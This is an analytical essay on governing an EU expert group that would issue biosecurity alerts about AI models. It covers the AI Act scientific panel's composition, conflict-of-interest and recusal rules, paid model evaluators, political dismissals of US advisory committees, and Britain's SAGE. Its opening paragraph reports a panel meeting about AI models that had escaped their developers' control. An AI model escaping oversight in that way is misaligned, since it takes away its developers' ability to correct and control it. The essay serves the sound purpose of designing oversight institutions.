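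The panel's first months suggest that its size does not determine its speed. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about AI models that had escaped their developers' control. By late November, members had contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The sixty experts did this in under seven weeks because the Commission had made the subject urgent. But at their meeting on 23 November, almost six months after their appointment, they were still discussing the scope of their first work on CBRN risks.

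### Eminence and current skill

The National Biodefense Science Board's charter calls for the country's "preeminent" experts. By contrast, Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, wanted the AI panel's members to be people in their twenties and thirties who work on the most advanced models, and warned against "a panel of retirees". He cited the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, where he thought the vice-chairs' practical expertise and long hours did much to get the code adopted.

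He is probably right about AI, where someone who last tested a model two years ago has missed several generations. The argument also applies to biology because, although laboratory methods change more slowly than AI models, practical skill fades. A postdoctoral researcher who did an experiment last month knows which step beginners usually get wrong, which a professor who has managed a large group for twenty years may have forgotten.

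Eminent members have easier access to ministers. A famous scientist with a permanent post also risks little by telling a government or a large company that it is wrong, whereas a 28-year-old researcher may hope to work for that company within a year. Older members may also remember previous alarms that came to nothing. The AI panel has both kinds of member, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the testing organisation Apollo Research. For a biological alert, the choice of rapporteur will matter more than the panel's average age. The rapporteur should be someone who still does the relevant work, with a better-known colleague to defend the result.

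### National quotas and depth

Zenner also objected to nationality quotas, which he writes that member states could insist on because the regulation needed their approval. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready to deal with the most advanced AI, and urged the Commission to use the exception that lets it put expertise before nationality. The Commission nevertheless found a member from each of the 27 EU countries. Outsiders cannot tell how many stronger candidates it turned down without seeing the applicants' files.

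There are practical reasons for the quotas. National authorities can ask the panel for help with their own enforcement, and a Latvian inspector, for example, will find it easier to work with an expert who speaks Latvian and knows the country's administration. Governments may also trust an alert more if their own nationals took part in the vote, which could matter a good deal if the alert led to restrictions on a popular product.

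The quotas reduced the panel's depth of expertise less than Zenner feared, because they are based on members' nationality rather than where they work. Five members, from Ireland, Italy, Spain, Austria and Finland, are current or former members of a single research centre at the University of Cambridge, which is outside the EU. Ten of the 60 belong to the ELLIS (2026) network of European AI researchers. The Commission could therefore recruit from strong groups and still meet the national minimums. But a panel with 29 European nationalities may have less varied views than it appears to, since people who have worked together often share assumptions about which risks are serious.

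Biosecurity fared worse because Nelson is Australian and Pannu Canadian, so both had to compete for the 12 seats open to people from outside the EU and EEA, as did Bengio and several leading specialists in AI testing. The Commission filled 11 of those seats, which left room for only one more biosecurity expert from a country such as Britain or the United States. If the draft Biotech Act's group has quotas, it could avoid this problem by leaving more seats open to non-Europeans in fields where Europe has few specialists.

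### Industry scientists and officials

People who work at AI companies know things that outsiders learn late or never, such as how a model behaves before safety training and how often users try to misuse it. But their employers would want advance notice of alerts. The AI panel's rules exclude them. Industry is represented on a separate Advisory Forum, which advises on the AI Act more broadly. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA (2026), says the forum has 174 members chosen from more than 700 applicants in industry, academia and civil society, plus five permanent members.

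Zenner accepts that many of the best AI researchers have some contact with industry, through grants or testing contracts, and thinks this is tolerable if enough of their colleagues have none. The case for admitting industry scientists is stronger in biology. A safety manager at a biotechnology company, such as the Ginkgo Bioworks employee on the NSABB's roster, knows how commercial laboratories screen orders and handle accidents, and may have no stake in whether a chatbot stays on the market. This becomes less true as biotechnology companies start to sell their own AI models.

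Companies can still appear as witnesses. If at least three panel members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside parties. The Commission must then publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. These hearings suit a discussion of how companies usually test for biological risk, but few companies would describe the weaknesses of an unreleased model knowing that their participation and the hearing's conclusions would be published.

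Government officials sit on the NSABB but cannot vote. Its charter requires at least one representative from each of eight departments and offices, including the office that oversees American intelligence. On the current roster, officials outnumber voting members by 11 to five. An intelligence official can tell members with clearance which dangers are more than theoretical, and the agriculture department's representative can point out if a proposed rule would close half the country's animal-disease laboratories. But the board advises these same departments, and members may hesitate to criticise a policy in front of the people who wrote it.

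The AI panel has no such representatives, though staff of the AI Office and the Commission's research centre run its secretariat. Its members must follow the EU's rules on classified information, and the Commission can consider security concerns when it assigns a task. The Commission could therefore show sensitive evidence to a team of three, and the other 57 members would vote based on what the team is allowed to tell them.

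## Conflicts of interest in a small field

Two or three specialists may write most of a biological alert, so it matters who else pays them. The European Commission's definition of a conflict of interest covers any interest that could compromise an adviser's independence, or that others could reasonably think could do so. An expert can therefore have a conflict without ever having given biased advice.

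### Where the ties come from

Few people understand both dangerous pathogens and AI models. A virologist who can judge a chatbot's laboratory advice is the person an AI company most wants to hire as a tester, and testing is one of the best ways to learn how the models behave. There are few testers. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for a July 2026 workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The participants suggested changes to the financial independence criteria that the AI Office plans to use to score organisations like theirs.

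Researchers who avoid company money often depend on the same few foundations. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is one of the largest private funders of work on both biological catastrophes and AI safety. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A researcher funded by Coefficient Giving may never have dealt with Anthropic, but critics notice indirect ties too. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN's new scientific panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed.

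Some critics of the UN Scientific Panel on AI have connections to it themselves. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel's first report contained no declarations of members' interests. They disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. Their publisher disclosed grants from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is among the panel's donors.

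Biologists also have an interest in their own research. In February 2022, when officials asked the NSABB to review the rules for risky virus experiments, its 16 voting members included several laboratory scientists and a retired vaccine executive from Merck. The NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) record that Mark Denison, a professor of microbiology, called the existing policy inadequate because it made an exception for vaccines and surveillance but did not address antiviral drugs. An active researcher is well placed to spot such a gap, but one who wanted fewer restrictions might make the same remark, and others at the meeting could not easily tell which was the case.

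### Declarations and publication

Nearly every system starts with a declaration of interests. The European Commission attached a declaration form to its 2025 call for members of the AI Act Scientific Panel. The form covers jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts, advisory boards and research support over the past five years, including research money that went to the candidate's institution. It also covers patents, past testimony, and current investments above €10,000 or 5% of the votes in a company. Candidates must also declare any interests of a spouse, parent or child that could seem to undermine their independence.

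This covers most formal ties, including foundation grants, but not the foundation's own shares in an AI company. No question is directly about a job the expert hopes to get next year, although the last one is a catch-all for anything else relevant.

Disclosure forms also work only if advisers fill them in properly and agencies check them. In 2009 the inspector general of the US health department examined the 2007 disclosure forms of advisers to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). For 97% of the advisers, the agency had accepted a form with at least one omission, and for 64% it had failed to identify or resolve a potential conflict. The second figure is more worrying than the first, which mostly reflects careless paperwork, since a missing date counted as an omission.

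At the European Commission, the officials who run an expert group usually also check its members for conflicts of interest. *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules* (C(2016) 3301) sets the general rules for these groups. Officials in the responsible unit assess the nature and size of each interest and how far it might sway the expert's advice. A head of unit or someone more senior must then decide what to do and record the reasons. For the AI panel, the secretariat checks for conflicts, and the AI Act requires the AI Office to actively manage and prevent them, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes.

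These officials know the subject, but they also need the group to finish its work and may have recruited the expert themselves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change instead has a standing committee review its authors' confidential declarations. Tucker and colleagues want a similar committee for the UN's AI panel, with rules on recusal.

Publishing the declarations lets journalists, rival companies and other scientists look for conflicts that officials missed. In 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ* that scientists who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic influenza had done paid work for companies that made the drugs it covered, and that WHO had not published those ties. An independent review later found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions during the 2009 pandemic, but the secrecy had already damaged trust.

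WHO now asks its experts about their interests over the past four years and discloses relevant ones at meetings and in reports. Its staff can let an expert take part fully, exclude them from some of the work, or exclude them altogether. The AI panel publishes its members' full declarations and biographies in a single PDF, though the Commission takes technical steps to keep the forms out of search results. American advisers usually file their forms confidentially.

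### Recusal and exclusion

A member who recuses herself stays on the body but leaves the discussion or the vote on one item. This suits a narrow conflict, because the group keeps her expertise for everything else. But her colleagues may already know her view on the item, and the group loses knowledge it needs to decide it.

On the AI panel, recusal would also make an alert harder to pass. Under the European Commission's 2025 regulation, the threshold stays at 31 votes however many members recuse themselves. If ten members stood aside from a vote on a company's model, the alert would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%. A company that had hired many of the best evaluators would benefit from their recusals even if they all acted properly. The panel could avoid this by basing the threshold only on members eligible to vote, but the Commission would probably have to amend the regulation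 first.

A simpler approach is to exclude conflicted experts outright, as the AI panel does by barring anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one. In the 2025 call, the ban is unconditional and runs from the date of application to the end of the term. The regulation is less clear because it adds the words "which could affect their independence", so a lawyer could argue that it allows a trivial contract. The AI Office may dismiss a member who breaks the rule.

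The ban covers the most obvious conflict but leaves officials to judge several others. It does not mention shares, foundation grants, or free access to models and computing power. It also does not cover a virologist whose laboratory depends on a biological AI model that the regulator might restrict.

Under the Commission's 2016 rules, a conflict of interest does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials can reject the applicant, bar the person from certain meetings, drafts or votes, or appoint the person openly as a representative of an interest that several stakeholders share. Representatives do not have to file a declaration of interests, because they are not expected to be independent. The European Ombudsman judged the 2016 system more robust and transparent than the one it replaced.

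These general rules would probably apply to the proposed Advisory Group on Biosecurity, because they cover advisory bodies that EU legislators create and the Commission manages, unless the founding law says otherwise. A biologist with a current contract at an AI company could then help write a warning for the AI panel, even though that contract would bar her from joining the panel. Lawmakers could prevent this by copying the panel's ban into the Biotech Act.

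### Cooling-off periods and waivers

The AI panel's ban applies only to current ties. Miles Brundage, one of its members, worked at OpenAI until 2024, which the rules allow as long as he declares it. A cooling-off period would extend the ban to a set time before members join, after they leave, or both. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years, according to *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). The European Food Safety Authority asks its experts to declare their interests from the past five years.

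The EU is more lenient with the experts who test AI models on the Commission's behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force in August, requires officials to consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. The company whose model is being tested can submit objections. The draft did not require these experts to declare their interests, an omission criticised by Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, but the final text does.

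Uuk also wanted to ban evaluators from taking a job with a model company for 12 months afterwards, so that they wouldn't write favourable reports in the hope of being hired. The final rules on evaluators contain no such ban. The same regulation does require a company's outside lawyers and technical experts who see the Commission's files to report any move to the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation. The Commission seems to have been more concerned about leaks of confidential information than about lenient evaluations.

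The United States relies heavily on waivers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires balanced membership and protection from special interests, but the strictest limits come from ethics law. Most outside experts on federal committees count as special government employees, and a criminal statute forbids them to work on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or an employer. The agency can waive this ban if it decides its need for the expert outweighs the potential conflict. An exemption also lets committee members advise on general policy that affects their outside employer only as part of a larger group.

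That exemption matters for the NSABB. At the February 2022 meeting, an official reminded members to disclose conflicts and recuse themselves where necessary, and the minutes record no recusals. The chair explained that the board was looking at policies as a whole, not individual grants. Scientists could therefore advise on policies that their own universities had to follow. An alert about one company's model would be different because it would affect that company in particular.

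### Whether ties predict votes

The best evidence comes from committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs, because they vote in public and their members' ties are on record. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of 16 such committees held between 2001 and 2004 (*JAMA*, 2006). They found that 28% of members and voting consultants had disclosed a conflict, but only 1% of members had recused themselves. Removing everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at most of the meetings they could analyse, but would not have changed the majority at any of them.

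Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study in the *Milbank Quarterly* covered 1,379 members over 15 years and compared different kinds of ties. Members with no ties voted for a company's drug about 52% of the time, compared with about 63% for members whose only tie was to that company. Members who sat on the company's advisory board and had no ties to its competitors voted for the drug about 84% of the time. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

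A 2020 review in the *BMJ* by Camilla Nejstgaard and colleagues combined four studies of 629 advisory committee reports. Favourable recommendations were 1.2 times as likely when there were conflicts of interest, with a range from 0.99 (practically no difference) to 1.45. The average effect is modest and slightly uncertain, and Pham-Kanter's results suggest that it is concentrated among people who work closely with a single company.

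None of these studies can show that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may choose advisers who already like their products. The difference hardly matters for alerts, since a group full of a company's admirers would be slow to issue one whether or not the company had paid them. The studies' figures also may not apply to advisers on AI and biology, who will usually have much thinner evidence than the large clinical trials drug committees rely on when they vote. Thinner evidence leaves more room for personal leanings.

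In 2025, Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that the share of members with a reported conflict of interest on the CDC's vaccine advisory committee fell from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, the year before the health secretary dismissed the whole committee. This shows that a committee can keep recruiting specialists while conflicts become uncommon. A panel on AI and biology may not be able to do the same, because AI biosecurity is a much smaller field than vaccine research.

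### The paid evaluator

Suppose an AI company pays a virologist to test whether its new model helps beginners recreate a virus. She reports that the model helps a little but that its safety filters are adequate. Months later, new evidence appears, and an advisory group asks her whether the model warrants an alert.

An adviser who has done contract work for a company may want more work from it. An alert would also suggest that she had missed something, so her reputation is at stake even if she never wants another contract. Her obligations depend on the advisory body's rules and on whether the contract has ended.

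| Rules | Her contract is still running | It ended six months ago |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act Scientific Panel | She cannot be a member | She can be a member if it ended before she applied; she declares it, and officials may keep her from drafting or voting |
| Commission's 2016 rules | She declares it; officials may reject her, restrict her role or make her an interest representative | The same assessment |
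| US federal advisory committees | She must stay out if an alert would directly affect her finances, unless she gets a waiver | The criminal ban probably no longer applies, but an ethics official may still keep her out because the tie is recent |
| WHO | She declares it; staff may admit her, limit her role or exclude her | The same assessment |

Read literally, the AI panel's ban covers only a member's own job and contracts, so a scientist employed by a testing firm could serve on the panel while the firm worked for OpenAI. She would have to declare the firm's work, and officials could still restrict her. American law is stricter here because it treats an employer's financial interests as the expert's own.

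None of the four rule sets deals well with secrecy. Her contract with the company probably forbids her to reveal what she found. If she takes part, she may have to sit silently while colleagues guess at results she already knows, or let those results shape her vote without being able to explain it. Recusal solves this for her but leaves the group without the information. A better solution is for the AI Office to use its legal powers to demand the test report from the company. If she names the model she tested in her declaration, the Office will know what to ask for.

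### The cost of strict exclusion

Strict rules may exclude the people who know most, since many of them learned about the leading companies' models by working for those companies. Zenner would tolerate some ties to industry, and Uuk takes a similar view of evaluators. Uuk proposed forbidding current ties from the start but disregarding past jobs and contracts until August 2028, while the field is still small. After that date, a conflict with any model company in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert. Ties between one and three years old would count only if they were with the company whose model was being tested, and even then would not always disqualify the expert.

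The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disagrees. Its letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argued that AI companies had funded so much academic research that officials could not manage the resulting conflicts and would have to eliminate them. It expected no shortage of independent candidates, because the Commission and member states already fund excellent academics. It suggested sending any conflicted experts to the separate Advisory Forum. It also warned that companies could get regulatory decisions overturned if the panel was not impartial, as happened in a pharmaceutical case at the EU's Court of Justice in March 2024. This is a strong practical reason for strict rules, because a company could use a panel member's undisclosed contract with one of its rivals to challenge an alert that was scientifically correct.

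The Commission has since filled every seat on the panel despite the ban on current ties, which mostly supports ICCL on AI expertise. However, the panel is short of biosecurity specialists, and although the ban may not have caused that shortage, it cannot have made recruiting them easier.

Excluded experts can still share what they know. Under the 2016 rules, a group can invite an outside specialist to a single meeting, and an invited independent expert need only tell the Commission about relevant interests beforehand. The virologist could explain her test and answer questions as far as her contract allows, then leave before the group deliberates. The group would lose her vote and her help with the draft, which matters little if other members can follow her explanation. The loss matters more if none of them can tell whether she has left something out. This is another reason to reserve several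 seats for people who could have done the test themselves.

The more lasting solution is to let experts learn about the models without taking the companies' money. Under its 2026 regulation, the European Commission can already appoint members of the AI panel directly as evaluators and demand the same access to a model that the company gives its own employees. A member who tested a model this way would have no financial tie to the company. She might still be reluctant to admit a mistake, and the panel's rules let officials move her to other work if the appointment could affect her independence.

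Public work would have to pay enough to compete. Most members of the Commission's expert groups receive no fee, and the 2016 rules capped the exceptional allowance at €450 a day. Uuk wants the Commission to fund training and independent testing organisations so that evaluation becomes a profession. Until that happens, the company that made a dangerous model will have paid to train many of the people best able to judge it.

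## Protection from dismissal and political pressure

Even a virologist who has never taken money from an AI company depends on whoever appointed her to the advisory body, and rules on company ties do not change this. Governments have their own reasons to dislike a warning, which might slow an industry that ministers are trying to attract or show that officials missed something.

A government that sets up an advisory body usually has six ways to influence it:

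- *Appointment.* It picks people who are likely to agree with it.
- *Removal.* It dismisses people who do not.
- *Budget and secretariat.* It decides how much money and staff the body gets. For example, the White House proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Board from $5 million to $3 million, according to Taylor (2026), in *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows*.
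- *Agenda.* Its officials decide what the members discuss, as at the NSABB.
- *Publication.* It holds back the advice, or the advisers' names, until the decision is past.
- *Empty seats.* It does not replace members who leave. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reported in August that the health secretary was seeking members for the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which had last met in 2024.

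Dismissals attract lawsuits and press coverage, but the other five methods of political pressure seldom do, so a list of dismissals shows only part of that pressure. But for two recent mass dismissals in the United States, each side's reasons and the aftermath are unusually well documented.

### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the CDC on vaccines since 1964. Its advice has unusual legal weight because federal law requires insurers to cover the vaccines it recommends once the CDC's director has adopted the recommendation. The committee also decides which vaccines a federal programme buys for low-income children. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members, and two days later he named the first replacements.

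Kennedy said the committee had to stop being a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to California Insider's *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel*. His other reason, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul*, was that restoring public trust mattered more than any agenda for or against vaccines. His department said that without the removals, the administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028.

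The complaint about conflicts of interest was out of date, since the share of members who reported one had fallen to 5% by 2024. Kennedy's concern about trust was better founded, as trust had been declining for years, but the dismissals did not restore it. In a September 2025 survey by KFF, a health research organisation, about half of Americans said they trusted the CDC for information on vaccines, the lowest share since the start of the pandemic. The White House had also fired the agency's director the month before, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of the dismissals.

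A stronger argument for letting a new president replace advisers is that voters cannot remove a vaccine committee, and it is awkward if the previous government's appointees influence what insurers must cover for most of the new president's term. However, the CDC's director could already decline to adopt the committee's recommendations, and an official with that power needs to replace the advisers only if he wants experts to agree with him in public.

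The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), the federal judge who heard the case accepted that officials have wide discretion in choosing advisers, but concluded that the new committee probably broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rule on balanced membership. He found that at most six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines. Selection used to take about two years and included a wide call for candidates, references and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy's officials had taken less than four months, even on generous assumptions.

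This was a preliminary ruling that the plaintiffs would probably win. For most of the members, Murphy had to rely on short official biographies because the government had submitted little else about their qualifications, and he acknowledged that some might have more relevant experience.

By then the advisers whom the government had appointed to replace ACIP's previous members had changed several recommendations. In 2025 they voted against the preservative thimerosal in flu vaccines and replaced routine COVID-19 vaccination with individual decisions between patients and doctors. They did the same for hepatitis B vaccination of babies whose mothers had tested negative. The government made its largest change in January 2026, when the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without involving ACIP.

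The government's lawyers argued that courts could not review such decisions. At one hearing, Murphy asked whether a court could review a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles, and the government's lawyer said no. Murphy disagreed, and on 16 March 2026 he blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees and suspended the committee's three votes and the new childhood schedule.

The government appealed only against the block on its appointees. At the hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained why the block was legally justified (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The court's list of filings showed no decision by late October (Georgetown Law, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v. Kennedy et al*).

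### Advice after the dismissals

The clearest effect was delay. Without the 13 appointees, ACIP lacked the quorum it needed to issue recommendations, and it did not meet between the March ruling and the October hearing. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), the government's lawyers Woodward and Zorn complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". The government says it cannot rebuild the committee while a court might block any new member. However, it waited six weeks after the ruling to appeal, and another six to ask for a faster schedule.

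Meanwhile, vaccine policy questions went unresolved. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration approved a flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults, but the CDC's process for advising doctors on vaccines had stalled. In *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026), former CDC director Rochelle Walensky lists other open questions, including whether babies should get an additional early dose during the measles outbreak and whether people over 75 need a second RSV vaccination. She also says the CDC had not discussed seasonal respiratory vaccines since 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the new committee's 2025 votes on flu and COVID-19 vaccines, unless she did not count its meetings as proper discussion.

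Medical societies now publish their own recommendations. Jason Goldman, a past president of the American College of Physicians, called this a "Band-Aid" because the societies lack the resources to replace ACIP. They also lack its legal powers. When the American Academy of Pediatrics published a vaccine schedule in August 2025, Kennedy warned doctors that they could lose their protection from lawsuits if they followed advice that differed from the CDC's.

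There is much less evidence on whether the new advice was good or whether people followed it. Murphy's findings concern the members' qualifications, which are only a rough guide to the quality of their advice. Vaccination rates among American schoolchildren were already falling before 2025, and nobody seems to have separated the effect of the dismissals from that decline or from Kennedy's own statements about vaccines.

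The case suggests that courts may act too slowly to protect a body that issues AI alerts. Kennedy emptied the committee in a day, but the first ruling took nine months, and even then Murphy did not reinstate the 17 former members. AI companies release several new models in nine months. A lawsuit also needs someone who has been harmed. The plaintiffs could sue because changes to vaccine recommendations made doctors spend time and money, but if a minister dismissed a biosecurity group whose advice was not binding, it is hard to see who could show a court a comparable injury.

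### The National Science Board

The National Science Board gives advice and oversees the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American research. On 24 April 2026 the White House sent termination emails to all 22 serving members. FABBS's *National Science Board Dismissed* (2026) prints the full message, which is two sentences long and gives no reason.

The White House explained its decision the following Monday, citing *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), in which the Supreme Court limited the powers of officials whom the Senate has not confirmed. Congress had stopped requiring Senate confirmation for the board's members in 2011, although the board still approves some of the foundation's budget plans and major programmes. The White House said it wanted to work with Congress to update the law.

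This raises a real legal question, but it does not explain why the members had to leave. In *Arthrex*, the Supreme Court dealt with the problem by letting a Senate-confirmed official review the decisions of patent judges, who kept their jobs. Julia Phillips, one of the dismissed members, told Taylor that the board knew about the ruling and already presented its positions to the foundation as recommendations. Some members' terms were due to end on 10 May, according to NTD's *National Science Board Members Removed, Says Top Democrat* (2026), so the president could have started replacing the board 16 days after the dismissals without firing anyone. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, pointed out that Trump had appointed a third of the people he fired.

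The board's 5 May meeting did not take place. According to The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026), its members had been preparing a report on the growing gap in research funding between the United States and China. No evidence has emerged that this report prompted the firings, although the government had reason to dislike it, having just proposed halving the foundation's budget.

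A banner reading "Pending New Appointments" soon replaced the list of members on the board's website, according to Zeitzer (2026), in *FASEB Issues Statement Commenting on Dismissal of National Science Board*. Lofgren and 31 other members of the House questioned the legal basis for the dismissals and demanded that the president reinstate the board. No court seems to have ruled on this. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Cutting Science Out* stresses the loss of public scrutiny. Federal advisory committees must deliberate in public, so outsiders can compare the advice a government receives with what it does, but only while the committee exists.

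These two cases are the most visible part of a larger change. Taylor cites a *Nature* analysis that found the administration had dissolved or merged more than 100 scientific advisory committees since January 2025. Some may have been redundant, and merging committees that do similar work can be legitimate. But an official who wants to silence a particular committee can easily include it in a broad reorganization.

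### Britain's pandemic advisers

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no fixed membership. The government's chief scientific adviser usually chairs it and chooses whom to invite for each emergency, so a critic can be left out without being dismissed.

SAGE began meeting about the new coronavirus in January 2020. The government published the participants' names on 4 May and the first minutes on 29 May, more than two months after the first national lockdown began. Patrick Vallance, then chief scientific adviser, told MPs that keeping the names secret protected members from threats and lobbying. The risk of threats was real, and in 2021 two men accosted Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, in a London park. But Whitty was already famous from televised briefings, so keeping SAGE's membership secret would probably not have protected him. The delay also prevented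 other scientists from checking SAGE's reasoning while their criticism might still have changed a decision. The public learned from a newspaper that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief aide, had attended SAGE meetings. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group that met in public.

Britain's Covid inquiry found in its first report (July 2024) that the advice ministers received before the pandemic had often been undermined by groupthink, the tendency of a close group to stop questioning its shared beliefs. Planners had prepared mainly for influenza and concentrated on coping with an outbreak, so they gave too little thought to stopping one. The inquiry also found that advisers had too little freedom to dissent and that ministers did not challenge them enough. It recommended regular use of "red teams", outsiders who look for flaws in a plan.

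The inquiry's second report, in November 2025, credited SAGE with producing good advice very quickly but found that ministers had not given it clear objectives. It also criticised ministers for repeatedly claiming to be "following the science", which blurred the line between advising and deciding. Scientists can estimate how many deaths a lockdown would prevent, but whether that justifies closing schools is a political judgement. When ministers present such a judgement as science, advisers get the blame if it proves unpopular, and may then be tempted to offer only advice they think the public will accept.

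An alert about an AI model raises the same issue. Experts can judge how much the model helps someone make a virus, but the regulator should decide whether that danger justifies restricting a product that millions of people use for other things, and should defend the decision as its own.

### Testing the safeguards

Lawmakers can protect advisers in several ways, and the AI Act Scientific Panel has some of these protections.

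| Safeguard | Experience elsewhere | AI Act Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Six-year terms did not save the National Science Board | Two-year terms, renewable |
| Removal only for cause | The White House gave the National Science Board's members no individual grounds | Mostly: the rules list grounds for dismissal, and disagreement is not one of them |
| Split appointing powers | One official appointed all of ACIP; the president appointed all of the National Science Board | No: the European Commission appoints every member |
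| Right to publish | SAGE's minutes came out months late | Partly: the secretariat must publish opinions promptly, with exceptions |
| Guaranteed secretariat | The NSABB depends on a government employee to call or approve its meetings | Yes, but the regulator's own staff help run it |

Fixed terms protect members mainly from a government that wants to avoid a public fight. Such a government has to wait for seats to become vacant, and if the terms overlap, it cannot replace everyone at once. Fixed terms offer little protection from a government willing to dismiss the whole board. The AI panel's terms give weaker protection because they are short and all end together in 2028. The Commission could then decline to reappoint members who had annoyed it, without formally dismissing them. Members who hope for a second term may keep that in mind when voting on an alert.

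A non-renewable term of five or six years would remove this incentive, but AI expertise goes out of date quickly. Laboratory knowledge lasts longer, so terms of about four years, with half the members leaving every two years, seem a reasonable compromise for a biosecurity group.

The panel's clearest advantage over the American bodies is that its members are better protected from arbitrary removal. Under its 2025 regulation, the European Commission may end an expert's appointment if the expert resigns or no longer meets the rules on independence, impartiality and confidentiality. It has no stated power to dismiss someone for giving unwelcome advice. A dismissed expert could probably ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, though the case might well outlast a two-year term.

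The grounds for dismissal are broad enough to be misused. An official could claim that a member who had often criticised one company lacked impartiality. The regulation does not provide for a hearing or an independent review before a dismissal, and the AI Office can dismiss an expert for breaching the independence rules. The AI Office also receives the panel's alerts, so officials embarrassed by a warning could look for a breach in the declaration of interests of the expert who drafted it. It would be safer to give the power of dismissal to someone outside the AI Office and require published reasons.

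Dividing the power to appoint members would have protected ACIP and the National Science Board better, because no single official could have replaced everyone. In the United States, leaders of both parties in Congress chose the members of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The European Commission, by contrast, appoints every member of the AI panel, including the chair. The European Parliament and the member states could each name a few experts to the proposed biosecurity group. This might bring in some political favourites, but a few weak appointments among 25 would do less harm than a single official who could replace all 25.

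The right to publish matters most when a government wants to ignore advice quietly. In 2009 Britain's home secretary dismissed David Nutt, chair of the government's advisory council on drugs, after he publicly criticised the government's cannabis policy. The following year the government issued principles that let scientific advisers discuss their advice in public even when it conflicts with policy, subject to normal confidentiality. SAGE's slowness to start publishing its advice in 2020 shows that such principles achieve little without a deadline for publication.

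The AI panel's secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations "without undue delay", but it can withhold confidential business information, trade secrets and anything that would disclose the "strategic interests of the Union". Almost any finding about a powerful AI model could fall under one of these exceptions. The publication rule does not mention alerts specifically. Members must keep confidential what they learn through the panel, and the Commission can dismiss them if they do not. A member who told a journalist about an alert that the AI Office had closed without acting could therefore lose her seat.

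Biological alerts need some secrecy, but the secretariat could still publish the date of each alert, the number of votes for and against, and whether the AI Office had acted, without naming the dangerous capability. Journalists and members of the European Parliament could then at least ask why the regulator had closed an alert that 50 of 60 experts supported.

The regulation guarantees the panel a secretariat. But the panel can adopt rules of procedure only if the secretariat proposes and agrees to them, so the secretariat's staff, who work for the office the panel advises, can block a change that would make the panel more independent. The regulation also sets no minimum budget and limits travel reimbursement to what the Commission's annual funds allow.

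None of these safeguards addresses groupthink, and some could make it worse. Members who are secure in their posts for years and choose their own topics may become comfortable with shared assumptions. The British planners who prepared for influenza came to share assumptions without pressure from a minister. An AI biosecurity group could make a similar mistake if, for example, all its members assumed that only complete beginners were worth testing. Before each alert vote, and before any decision not to issue an alert, the group could ask two or three outsiders with security clearance to argue the opposite case.

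## Deciding when the evidence justifies an alert

Even independent, well-chosen members who are free to raise any question have to agree on how much evidence justifies an alert. If they wait for proof, the warning may come after somebody has used the model, but officials will stop reading the alerts if they warn at every bad sign. The committees that advise WHO on outbreaks have faced the same choice for years, and their public statements are the best record of how such groups decide.

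### What members can see

A company's own test results are usually the most informative evidence. Its staff can test a model before release with the safety filters off, and they know which experiments went badly. But the company also chooses which tests to run and what to publish, so members should ask for the full results, including those it left out of its report.

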